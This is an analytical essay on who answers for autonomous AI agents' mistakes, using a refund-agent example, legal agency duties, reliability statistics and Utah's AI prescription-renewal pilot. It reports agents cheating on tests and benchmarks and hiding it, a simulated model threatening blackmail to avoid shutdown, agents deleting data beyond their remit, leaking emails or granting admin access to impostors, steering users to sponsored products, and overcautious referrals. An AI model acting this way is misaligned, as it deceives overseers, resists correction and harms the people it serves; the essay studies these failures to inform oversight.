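# Accountability for autonomous AI agents and where responsibility sits in system design

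## What accountability means and how AI agents strain it

An AI agent is a software system that takes a goal from a person, then chooses and carries out the steps toward it. Most agents today combine a language model (a program that has learned to produce text from huge quantities of it) with a memory and with tools that let the model send messages, search databases or move money. Companies use agents to write software and to run parts of their business. When an agent makes a serious mistake, it cannot lose a licence, pay compensation or go to prison, so some person or organisation has to answer in its place. People disagree about who that should be, partly because they mean different things by "accountable".

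### Setting a goal and leaving the means open

For decades engineers could assume that software responds to people and does not act. Agents break that assumption, according to *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how to write requirements for them. The programmer of an ordinary refund system decides in advance which cases lead to a payment. Someone who sets up an agent for the same job describes the result they want and leaves the agent to work out how to reach it. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses this distinction to define an agent. Under its definition, a robot that follows a path its engineers laid down is not an agent, because it generates none of that path at run time, while it is acting.

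A person can give an AI agent a clear goal without choosing how it pursues that goal, and may get results they would never have picked. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two experiments by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one, Claude ran a small vending machine in Anthropic's office, with instructions to stock it, set prices and make a profit. It sourced drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Newer models and better oversight tools improved the office business, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters and gave away a PlayStation 5. In the other experiment, a simulation, Claude had a broad goal such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It read in company emails that managers planned to shut it down, and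 it threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Both experiments date from 2025, and neither measures how often such behavior occurs.

An agent with access to a payment system can spend money, but that does not mean anyone has authorised it to do so for every purpose. Existing access controls check who is performing an operation. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction* finds no existing mechanism that ties an agent's authority to the goal it is pursuing, for example by letting it pay for one purpose but not another.

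The word "autonomous" confuses discussions of accountability because it has two meanings. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, point out that engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers after Kant use it for a being that can give itself moral law. A company that blames a failure on its agent's "autonomous behaviour" relies on the second meaning to end an inquiry, when the first meaning is a reason to begin one. Medsker and Virmani insist that in every such failure, humans defined the agent's permissions and authorised its deployment. They are right, but this settles less than they suggest, because a person can authorise a deployment without choosing, or even foreseeing, a particular act.

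### A relation between two parties

Scholars define accountability in many ways. A review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations, cited in *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), found 113 conceptions of it. The definitions still share a common core. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be one person, such as a superior or a journalist, or a body such as a court. It need not be the party that gave the actor the job.

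Cranefield and Oren divide the process into three phases, following Thomas Schillemans, another scholar of public administration. For example, a shop assistant might pay a refund by mistake. In the information phase, she tells her manager what she did and what she relied on. In the debating phase, the manager asks why she didn't look in the stockroom, and she defends herself, perhaps by saying that the returns screen was down. In the judgment phase, the manager decides whether she acted properly and what should follow.

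Scholars have argued over whether that last phase is essential. Bovens holds that the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" so that the definition can include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anybody but still secure redress. Transparency alone does not meet his definition either, because a company could publish every log its agent produces without anybody having to answer questions about them.

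Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, paying compensation, and preventing the failure from recurring. An agent can help with some of these by supplying a log and even an explanation, and its engineers can change it so that it does not repeat the mistake. But it has no means of compensating anyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports critics' objection that computers cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. With present agents, at least, a person or a firm has to face the consequences in the judgment phase.

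### Responsibility and liability

People often confuse two senses of responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to see that something gets done. Backward-looking responsibility links someone to a failure that has already happened. The shop assistant had a forward-looking responsibility to check returns before paying. Whether she also bears backward-looking responsibility for the mistaken refund depends on whether she contributed to it, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Most accounts of moral responsibility share these three conditions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the returns screen really was down, it is doubtful that she meets the second condition.

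Someone can be causally responsible for an outcome without having to account for it. Cranefield and Oren borrow an example about a bus passenger who leaves an empty seat between two strangers, who then meet and marry. The passenger had a part in the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation. Conversely, the shop assistant's manager may have to explain the refund to the finance department although he was at lunch when she paid it. Companies record this separation in the RACI matrix, a table that marks who does each task and who answers for it.

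Legal liability also differs from accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes accountable parties as those who step forward to answer for a harm, and liable parties as those who step forward to compensate its victims. The same party is often both, since courts tend to make blameworthy people pay. Under strict liability, though, a court can order payment without proof of fault, and the victim may be compensated without receiving an explanation.

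### The problem of many hands

The examples so far have involved one person and one mistake, but organisations rarely fail so simply. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014), he rejects two simple responses. A leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and doing so tends to cut short the search for others who were responsible. Blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson prefers to describe the failure more narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage of a massive oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when they drilled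 the well. He concedes that this approach does not account for all the harm, which in a large disaster can exceed the sum of everyone's individual faults.

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, brought the problem to computing in 1996. She found it at four levels: firms in which no one person makes every development decision, groups of engineers who each write a part, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and poor follow-up of accident reports played a part, and the researchers who analysed the accidents found it hard to blame any single person.

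AI agents increase the number of parties involved in producing an outcome. The example from here on is a retailer that uses an agent to read complaints and pay refunds. At least six parties shape what this agent does. Those that make the model or the agent are its providers, and the organisation that uses the agent is its deployer.

| Party | In the refund example | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
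| Model trainer | A company that develops a general-purpose language model | How the model interprets instructions and evidence |
| Host | A cloud company | The computers on which the model runs |
| Application developer | A software firm that sells customer-service agents | The agent's standing instructions, its tools and its tests |
| Tool provider | A parcel-tracking company | What the agent can find out about a return |
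| Deployer | The retailer, through its head of customer service | The refund policy and the spending limit |
| User | A support worker at the retailer | The goal for the day |

Modular supply chains can lead each participant to take responsibility only for the component it controls, a pattern that Widder and Nafus drew from interviews with engineers and that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also discusses. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know the risks it is supposed to manage: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may arise only when the parts interact, and so stay hidden until the whole system is in use.

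Older software had these problems too, but the way contributions mix while an agent runs is newer. The agent acts on a combination of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model has generated and whatever its tools return. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) treats this mix as a many-hands problem in its own right. The model is also the product of many hands. Training merges many contributors' judgments into one set of weights, the numbers that determine its output, and *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) warns that people then lose sight of the contributors behind the model. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, had already described this nesting of many hands within many hands, but they regard tracing a harm back through it as a technical challenge that engineers can address.

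### A refund for goods that never came back

The support worker tells the retailer's agent to clear the backlog of complaints by evening. One customer has written that she sent back a £240 coffee machine and wants a refund. The agent queries the parcel-tracking tool, which returns the status "return registered", meaning only that the customer has printed a label. Under the retailer's policy, the agent should refund promptly once a return is "confirmed", and it treats "registered" as "confirmed". The head of customer service has set a £300 limit below which no employee reviews a payment, so the agent issues the refund while the coffee machine is still in the customer's kitchen.

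The customer owes the money back, but that does not settle who is accountable for the agent's decision to pay her. The others involved can each offer a truthful defense. The model company's engineers built a general model and never saw the refund policy. The cloud company only ran the computers. The software firm's agent passed its tests, and the retailer wrote the policy and the limit. The parcel-tracking company reported an accurate status, which its documentation explains. The head of customer service approved a policy and a limit but never saw this complaint, and he relied on the software firm's assurance that its agent checks returns. The support worker asked for an empty queue and did not choose anyone for a refund.

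Suppose the finance director notices the loss and tries to hold somebody to account. She begins with the head of customer service, who can give her the agent's log. It shows the complaint, the tracking status and the payment, but does not establish why the model took "registered" to mean "confirmed". In the debate that follows, he can defend the limit he set but can only guess why the model decided as it did. If she penalises him, he is punished for a payment he had no chance to stop, while the engineers who might have told the agent what each status means work for another company and owe her only what the contract requires. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, describe a general pattern in which developers cannot see how models reach their conclusions, users cannot fully control them, and organisations struggle to trace decisions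 afterwards. They call the result a responsibility gap, a term that goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

It is less clear whether the refund is such a gap. Thompson's advice to describe the failure more narrowly helps somewhat. Although nobody chose to give this customer £240, somebody chose to let payments under £300 go out unreviewed, and somebody wrote "confirmed" without saying what would confirm a return.

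Five views compete over who should answer in cases like this. The first is that agents should not hold professional authority, because they lack the record it rests on, which is past performance under real conditions, tied to a lasting identity with something to lose. Opponents reply that an agent could build such a record, earn authority through it and eventually answer for itself. A third, more managerial view would use a responsibility matrix to make a named person responsible for each agent. A fourth is that naming a person comes too late unless people have decided before deployment what the agent may do at the system boundary, where its output takes effect outside the system, as when it makes a payment. The fifth is that no division of responsibility among individuals can be complete, however carefully people draw it up.

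## The view that agents lack the record on which professional authority rests

Patients usually cannot tell whether a surgeon's plan is good, but they rely on the surgeon's judgment. So does the hospital, which lets the surgeon change the plan during the operation without asking anyone. People who hold the first of the five views can accept that an AI agent might be equally good at its job. They object that the surgeon earned this freedom through years of examination and practice, much of it in front of colleagues, and that no agent has a comparable history. The objection also applies to more routine work, such as when the retailer's agent decided, from its own reading of a status message, that a coffee machine had come back.

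### What lets a surgeon decide

A surgeon must pass examinations set by other doctors before being licensed, and the licensing body can later expel the surgeon from the profession. New surgeons operate under supervision for years, and senior colleagues give them harder cases as they improve. Those colleagues continue to review complications and deaths among the surgeons' patients. A patient injured by a surgeon's carelessness can sue for malpractice, and insurers consider such claims when they set their prices. Lawyers and brokers go through versions of the same process, although a broker's training may last only a few weeks.

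An examination tests what a doctor knows before he can hurt anybody, and supervised practice lets others see what he does when a case goes wrong. Lawsuits, insurance premiums and the threat of losing his licence give him a reason to be careful when nobody is watching. A bad year at one hospital also damages the reputation he carries to the next.

Sociologists disagree about what professional authority is for. In *Profession of Medicine* (1970), Eliot Freidson treated control over one's own work as the mark of a profession, and argued that society lets doctors regulate themselves because it believes they can and will. Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), described occupations competing for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to deal with a certain kind of problem. Magali Sarfatti Larson was more suspicious of the professions, and in *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977) presented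 them as projects to control a market and raise their members' status. If Larson is even partly right, the lack of a licence is weak evidence that an outsider is incompetent, and doctors or lawyers who object to AI agents have incomes to protect. Her account is a reason to examine the checks behind a licence rather than rely on the licence itself, but it doesn't justify letting an outsider work unchecked.

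The patient sees few of those checks herself. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree when she cannot follow their dispute. He identified five kinds of evidence she might use: the arguments the experts put to each other, how many other experts agree, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and past performance. He thought past performance might be her best guide, because laypeople can often check whether a judgment was right even if they couldn't have made it themselves. For example, someone without the astronomical training to calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

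Goldman was writing about people, and most of the other kinds of evidence he described are weaker when the expert is an AI agent. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer about as easily as for a right one. Agreement between agents is also weaker evidence when they are copies of one model. Goldman warned that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's opinion if they would have repeated whatever he told them, and ten copies of a model are in much the same position. An agent has no finances of its own to inspect for signs of bias, while the company behind it may have commercial interests that a user never sees. Outside appraisal is more promising, since several organisations now test models independently, but there is no agreement on what score an agent would need before being allowed to do a given task. The track record therefore matters more for an agent than for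 the surgeon.

### Four duties of a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, as a broker does when she sells a client's house. The principal is generally bound by what the agent does within her authority, including her mistakes, so the agent owes the principal certain duties. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that current AI agents cannot fulfil any of four such duties in American law: loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience.

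A loyal agent acts only in the principal's interest. A broker breaks this duty if she steers her client toward a house because it earns her a higher commission. Although an AI agent has no interest in a commission, its provider might. Cheong and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which 23 language models recommended products to users. Most of the models favored sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. Outsiders can also get an agent to act against its owner's interest, because it processes instructions in the same way as everything else it reads. In tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone who was not the owner described the request as urgent.

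Obedience runs into the same difficulty, since an agent that cannot identify who is speaking cannot determine whom to obey. Shapira and colleagues obtained administrator access to one agent by using a false display name in a new channel. A legal agent must also carry out lawful instructions and refuse unlawful ones, and models fail at both. They miss some of a user's constraints when there are many, and people have used few resources to get around the training that should make models refuse harmful requests.

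Disclosure means telling the principal what she would want to know. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues tested assured a researcher that it had deleted certain names. It had removed them from its long-term memory file, but they were still in the text of the current session. Cheong and colleagues do not call this a lie, because the agent did not distinguish between the two kinds of storage and so could not answer accurately. Agents are also bad at estimating costs. On the same coding task, one run of a model can use thirty times as many tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) as another.

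The duty of care is the one most directly tied to track records. A court judges an agent by what a reasonable agent in her role would have done, not by whether she tried her best. It can do this because licensing exams, earlier malpractice cases, professional codes, peer review and insurance prices have all helped form a shared idea of competent work. A judge who hears a case against the surgeon can call other surgeons as witnesses. The refund agent has no such community. Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks, but developers design them to rank models. A judge could not tell from a score of 90% on a customer-service benchmark whether reading "registered" as "confirmed" was an understandable slip or a gross one.

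Agents' worst mistakes also differ in kind from human ones. Another agent in the tests by Shapira and colleagues reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Cheong and colleagues argue that a standard built around the errors of competent people is little use for judging such failures.

Even if courts and engineers agreed on a standard of care, something would still have to make AI agents keep to it. A human agent keeps her duties partly because she could lose money, her reputation or, at worst, her freedom by breaking them. Agency law uses this self-interest to enforce those duties, but an AI agent has no such interest for a lawsuit to act on. Any caution has to come from training or explicit instructions. Cheong and colleagues conclude that the standard once used to judge an agent's conduct becomes a specification that somebody has to write in advance.

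The documented failures are the weaker part of this case. Human agents also break all four duties, which is why the law has them, and Cheong and colleagues do not compare the failures they collect with how often people fail at the same work. Without that comparison, the failures prove little. They also concede that the failures may look different in a year. Their points about the missing baseline and the missing stake are stronger because neither depends on how often agents fail, and even a flawless agent would have nothing to lose.

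Whether it matters that an agent has nothing to lose depends on what people want from it. Drivers rely on a bridge, which also has nothing to lose, because engineers inspected it and a public authority answers for it. The companies that build and deploy agents do have money and reputations at stake, and courts have long made employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit at work. The agent's lack of a stake is therefore a much stronger objection to treating it as a professional in its own right than to using it under the authority of somebody who has one.

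### Skill without standing

When a regulator strikes off a surgeon, the surgeon keeps his skill, which is the ability to do the work, but loses his standing, the recognised position in which others may rely on his judgment without checking it. A newly qualified doctor may have the standing for a procedure that she has performed only a few times. People who argue about AI agents often treat evidence about skill as if it settled the question of standing, or evidence about standing as if it settled the question of skill.

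The software architect Neal Ford bases his case against agents largely on skill. In Mezzalira's account of a 2026 conversation between Ford and fellow author Sam Newman, Ford placed current agents somewhere between novice and advanced beginner on the Dreyfus model, a scale that continues through competent and proficient to expert. Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus developed the model around 1980 in work for the US Air Force, and Patricia Benner later brought it into nursing. In Ford's view, agents can follow a recipe, and can borrow one from a neighboring field when they get stuck, but they do not understand why any recipe works.

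His example is an agent that has to make all of a program's tests pass. When one fails, the agent replaces the condition being tested with one that is always true, so that the test passes. Newman had come across a similar case, in which an agent edited a build file so that the system silently ignored failed steps.

As a description of skill, Ford's claim was out of date by the end of the year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which novices do not do. Ford could reply that the Dreyfus stages describe how someone works, not how good the results are, so a system might produce expert work by following a recipe. That may be so, but the label "novice" would then no longer predict the quality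 of the work, which is what a client wants to know.

Agents do less well on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, so this gap may not last. For now, though, it weakens agents' claim to professional authority, because the hardest professional decisions are often ones that no automatic test can quickly check, such as a surgeon's decision whether to operate at all.

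Ford's example of the rigged test has held up better than his scale. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis, a researcher at the security company Dreadnode, reports a test of 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions, with each of the 1,518 runs audited individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successes involved cheating. Models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answers in the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but the models solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly, so the raw scores overstated their skill by more than half. Earlier audits had suggested that cheating was a marginal problem. The US standards agency NIST, for example, had found it in only 0.3% of the logs it examined from Cybench, a similar benchmark.

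An agent's own account of its work is worth little until somebody else has checked it, unless the agent faces a serious risk for falsifying it. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks in 2026, and all five cheated. Most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Part of a surgeon's record also comes from his own notes, but he risks his licence if he falsifies them.

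The first view therefore still holds in a narrower form, despite the advance in agents' skill. An agent may do better work than the people it replaces and still lack professional standing, because no outside body has watched it handle cases that went wrong and there is no accepted standard for judging it. And even if an agent beats skilled programmers on average, a client still doesn't know whether it will do as well on her job.

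### Accuracy and consistency

When engineers in aviation and nuclear power certify a system, they look beyond its average performance to whether it behaves the same way every time, copes with disturbances, gives warning when it is likely to fail, and limits the damage when it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) adapted these criteria to AI agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 general-assistant tasks, such as looking things up on the web and working with files. The other simulates an airline's customer-service desk, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in almost half of the airline benchmark's 50 tasks, so they used only the other 26.

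They ran each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds all five times scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, because its failure is predictable. Its owner will soon learn not to give it that task, whereas an agent that fails one time in five for no visible reason is harder to manage.

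Across models released over 24 months, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and close to zero on the general tasks. Consistency was low for every model, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on it, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. The agents coped well when Rabanser and colleagues made their tools fail at random, but many did worse when the same instruction was reworded. At the retailer, a customer's refund could therefore depend on how the support worker phrased her request. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models.

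Cheong and colleagues rely on an earlier version of this study, which covered 14 models over 18 months, and report that gains in accuracy had not led to gains in reliability. The published version corrects an error in the consistency calculation and supports a milder conclusion. Recent models broke the rules much less often, and their stated confidence matched their success more closely, but they did not consistently get better at identifying which answers were wrong.

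The evidence is also limited because the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do. Rabanser and colleagues used one software setup for each benchmark and relied on a language model to identify violations. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than the strongest models available in December 2026, which may be more consistent. METR's headline measure doesn't show whether they are, because it tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time. By that measure, the best public models now reach 27 hours of skilled human work. This is remarkable, but a surgeon who succeeded at only half of long operations would not be allowed to work unsupervised.

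### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose the retailer's agent has paid refunds for months without a known error. How much can the head of customer service conclude from that?

Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate. If refunds are independent, the chance of *n* refunds in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher failure rate would make such a run too unlikely to be plausible. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

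After 300 clean refunds, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean refunds. With a single failure among those 30,000, the rate could be as high as about 1 in 6,300.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers do.

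The refund figures overstate the evidence, because real tasks are not independent. They arrive in groups, such as a hundred complaints about parcels that went through the same carrier in the same week. If the agent misreads the phrase "return registered" once, it will probably do so again for other customers in that group. Statisticians measure this with a correlation that runs from 0, when the outcomes of refunds in a group are unrelated, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. For groups of size *m* with correlation *r*, dividing the number of tasks by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* roughly gives the equivalent number of independent tasks. With groups of 100 and a correlation of only 0.05, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 30,000 refunds are then equivalent to about 5,040 independent ones, and the bound weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,700.

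| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed if independent | Clean tasks needed in groups of 100 with correlation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,785 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 17,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 178,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1,785,000 |

The last row is realistic, since Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest grade requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000.

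The correlation can't be estimated from a record with no failures, so the head of customer service has to assume a figure. He has reason to assume a high one, because a hundred copies of one model are far more likely to all misread the tracking status in the same way than a hundred clerks, a few of whom would ask a colleague what it meant. If the correlation were 1, his 30,000 refunds would provide only as much evidence as 300, and he could rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

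He also has to assume that someone would have noticed the failures. Customers complain when they wait too long for their money, but mostly keep quiet when they receive money they are not owed. The £240 for the coffee machine would have counted as a success until someone compared the payments with the stock. In this respect the retailer's record resembles the benchmark scores that Kouremetis examined, which looked much better before anyone inspected the runs.

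The arithmetic also depends on future tasks resembling past ones. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* that in regulated fields such as medicine, professional obligations cannot pass to an automated system on the basis of benchmark accuracy, because real use brings rare events and unfamiliar questions about the limits of the system's authority. Similarly, the agent's record of thirty thousand refunds for kettles and coffee machines is little evidence of what it will do during a product recall.

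By these standards, no surgeon has an adequate record either. Five hundred operations without a death leave an upper bound of about 1 in 170 on his death rate, and at 300 operations a year he would need a century to reach 30,000. Hospitals give him authority because they know other things about him. He trained in the same way as thousands of other surgeons whose results are known, he tends to slow down or call a colleague when he is unsure, and he will suffer if he is careless. An agent mostly lacks these other grounds, so its record has to make up for them. Without that difference, it would be unfair to hold an agent to a stricter statistical standard than a surgeon. An agent can build a record much faster, though, since a large retailer might process 30,000 refunds in a few weeks.

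### When a new version replaces the old one

A record is evidence about whatever produced it. A surgeon's record still applies to her work today because she is the same person who operated last year. A model, standing instructions, several tools and a spending limit together produced the retailer's record. If someone changes any of these, the failure rate may change too, and nobody can predict by how much from the old record.

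Changing the model can greatly change how often an agent cheats. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that this test uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

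In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, and Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. A retailer that moved from the first model to the second would still be using "Gemini", but its experience with the old model would be a poor guide to the new one. Knowing the generation does not help much either, since Gemini 4 Hydrogen, whose report Gray Swan dates six days before Neon's, cheated in 18.6% of runs. The scenarios are designed to expose cheating, so these percentages do not predict how often an agent would cheat at the retailer, but they do show that models from the same developer can behave very differently.

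The tracker is also relevant to Ford's argument. Mezzalira takes Ford and Newman to be saying that an agent's inventiveness cannot be separated from its tendency to cheat. In the tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models available, cheated in 0.8% of runs. The two may be linked, but developers can evidently weaken the link a great deal.

New instructions can also change an agent's behavior, sometimes in unintended ways. When Kouremetis told the models not to cheat and spelled out the consequences, the average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four of the 22 models cheated more when given an instruction against cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. A manager who adds a sensible warning to an agent's instructions will probably improve its behavior, but cannot be sure without testing the agent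 again.

Changes to tools are the easiest to miss. The parcel-tracking company might split its "return registered" status into two. Nobody at the retailer would have changed the agent, but it would now be reading messages that had not appeared in any of the refunds it had processed without error.

Discarding the whole record after every change would be too strict. An airline pilot who moves to a different type of large aircraft keeps her licence but has to qualify on the new type before she flies passengers in it. The retailer could likewise treat its old record as partial evidence and test the changed agent on a fixed set of difficult refunds. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeated testing of this kind, because reliability can decline unnoticed as conditions shift. Airlines can tell one type of aircraft from another, but there is no comparable rule for deciding which changes to an agent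 are large enough to matter, since its success may depend on the wording of a sentence.

The retailer also has little time to build a record. At 200 refunds a day, it would need 150 days to reach 30,000 and nearly two and a half years to reach the 178,500 that the grouped calculation requires. Developers release many new models in that time. The retailer could keep its old model for as long as the provider runs it, but a retailer that had stayed with Gemini 3.8 Flash to protect its record would have kept the model that cheated in 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs.

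## The view that agents can earn authority and answer for themselves

Some people think AI agents can earn authority much as new surgeons do, by starting without a record and building one under supervision. They accept that today's agents have little history and nothing to lose, but they think institutions can change that. An agent could be supervised until it had proved itself, and courts could draw on money set aside in its name if it did harm.

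### Widening an agent's authority in stages

Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with a narrow set of tasks, and a person approves each action before it takes effect. If the agent meets a standard set in advance, people let it act first and check the results afterwards, and later they check only a sample. They can also give it harder tasks, or move it back a stage if its results get worse. At the retailer, an employee might approve every refund for the first month. The agent might then pay refunds of up to £20 by itself, while someone compares them with the warehouse's stock each evening. The £300 limit that allowed the coffee-machine refund would come near the end of such a scheme.

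Agents could accumulate cases much faster than people, because many copies can work at once. Doctronic's AI system, which answers medical questions, was serving tens of thousands of people a day in 2025, according to the company's proposal in Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). At 20,000 a day, the system would have as many conversations in eight days as a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, has in a 35-year career. But those conversations only count toward a record if somebody checks how they turned out, and copies of one model tend to repeat each other's mistakes.

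### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe drugs. Under the agreement, signed in October 2025, the state does not enforce that rule against Doctronic for 12 months, as long as Doctronic's agent only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The agent covers nearly 200 common drugs and no controlled substances. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The agent looks up her latest prescription, asks about side effects, allergies and anything else she takes, and applies clinical guidelines. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

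Doctors check less of the agent's work as the pilot goes on. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce explains that the state did set pass marks in a later agreement with Legion, whose agent renews psychiatric prescriptions.

| Doctors' review | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | First 250 patients, no pass mark | First 250 requests, more than 98% agreement |
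| Afterwards, in every case | Next 1,000 patients, no pass mark | Next 1,000 requests, more than 99% agreement |
| Afterwards, in a sample | 5–10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

In the first five months, Doctronic's agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives a higher agreement rate of 97%, but it counts a renewal as appropriate if either the first doctor or a second one approved it, so a second opinion can raise the rate but not lower it.

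Neither figure would meet the standard that Utah set for Legion, but a human doctor might not meet it either. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, Utah officials report that the reviewing doctors agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other.

About three months in, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents involving the agent, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between agent and doctor as worse than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

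This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for letting the agent work alone. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone cannot establish that the agent is safe to act independently, and points out that a refill request is sometimes a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. The reviewing doctors judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered, so if the agent never asked about a new symptom, the doctor could easily miss it too, and the case would count as agreement.

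The pilot has also moved slowly. Seven months in, doctors were still approving every renewal, so the record grew only as fast as they could review them. Even 1,250 flawless renewals, enough to complete both stages of full review, could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 400. Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the next stage. If that is right, it will review far fewer than the agreement requires.

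Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how often doctors had found it too cautious. The tuned agent would be trusted on the record of a more cautious version. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, describes a related danger she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change a system substantially after customers have accepted it, without facing the same scrutiny again. People who favour graduated autonomy can reply that a significant change should send the agent back a stage, which is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which changes are significant.

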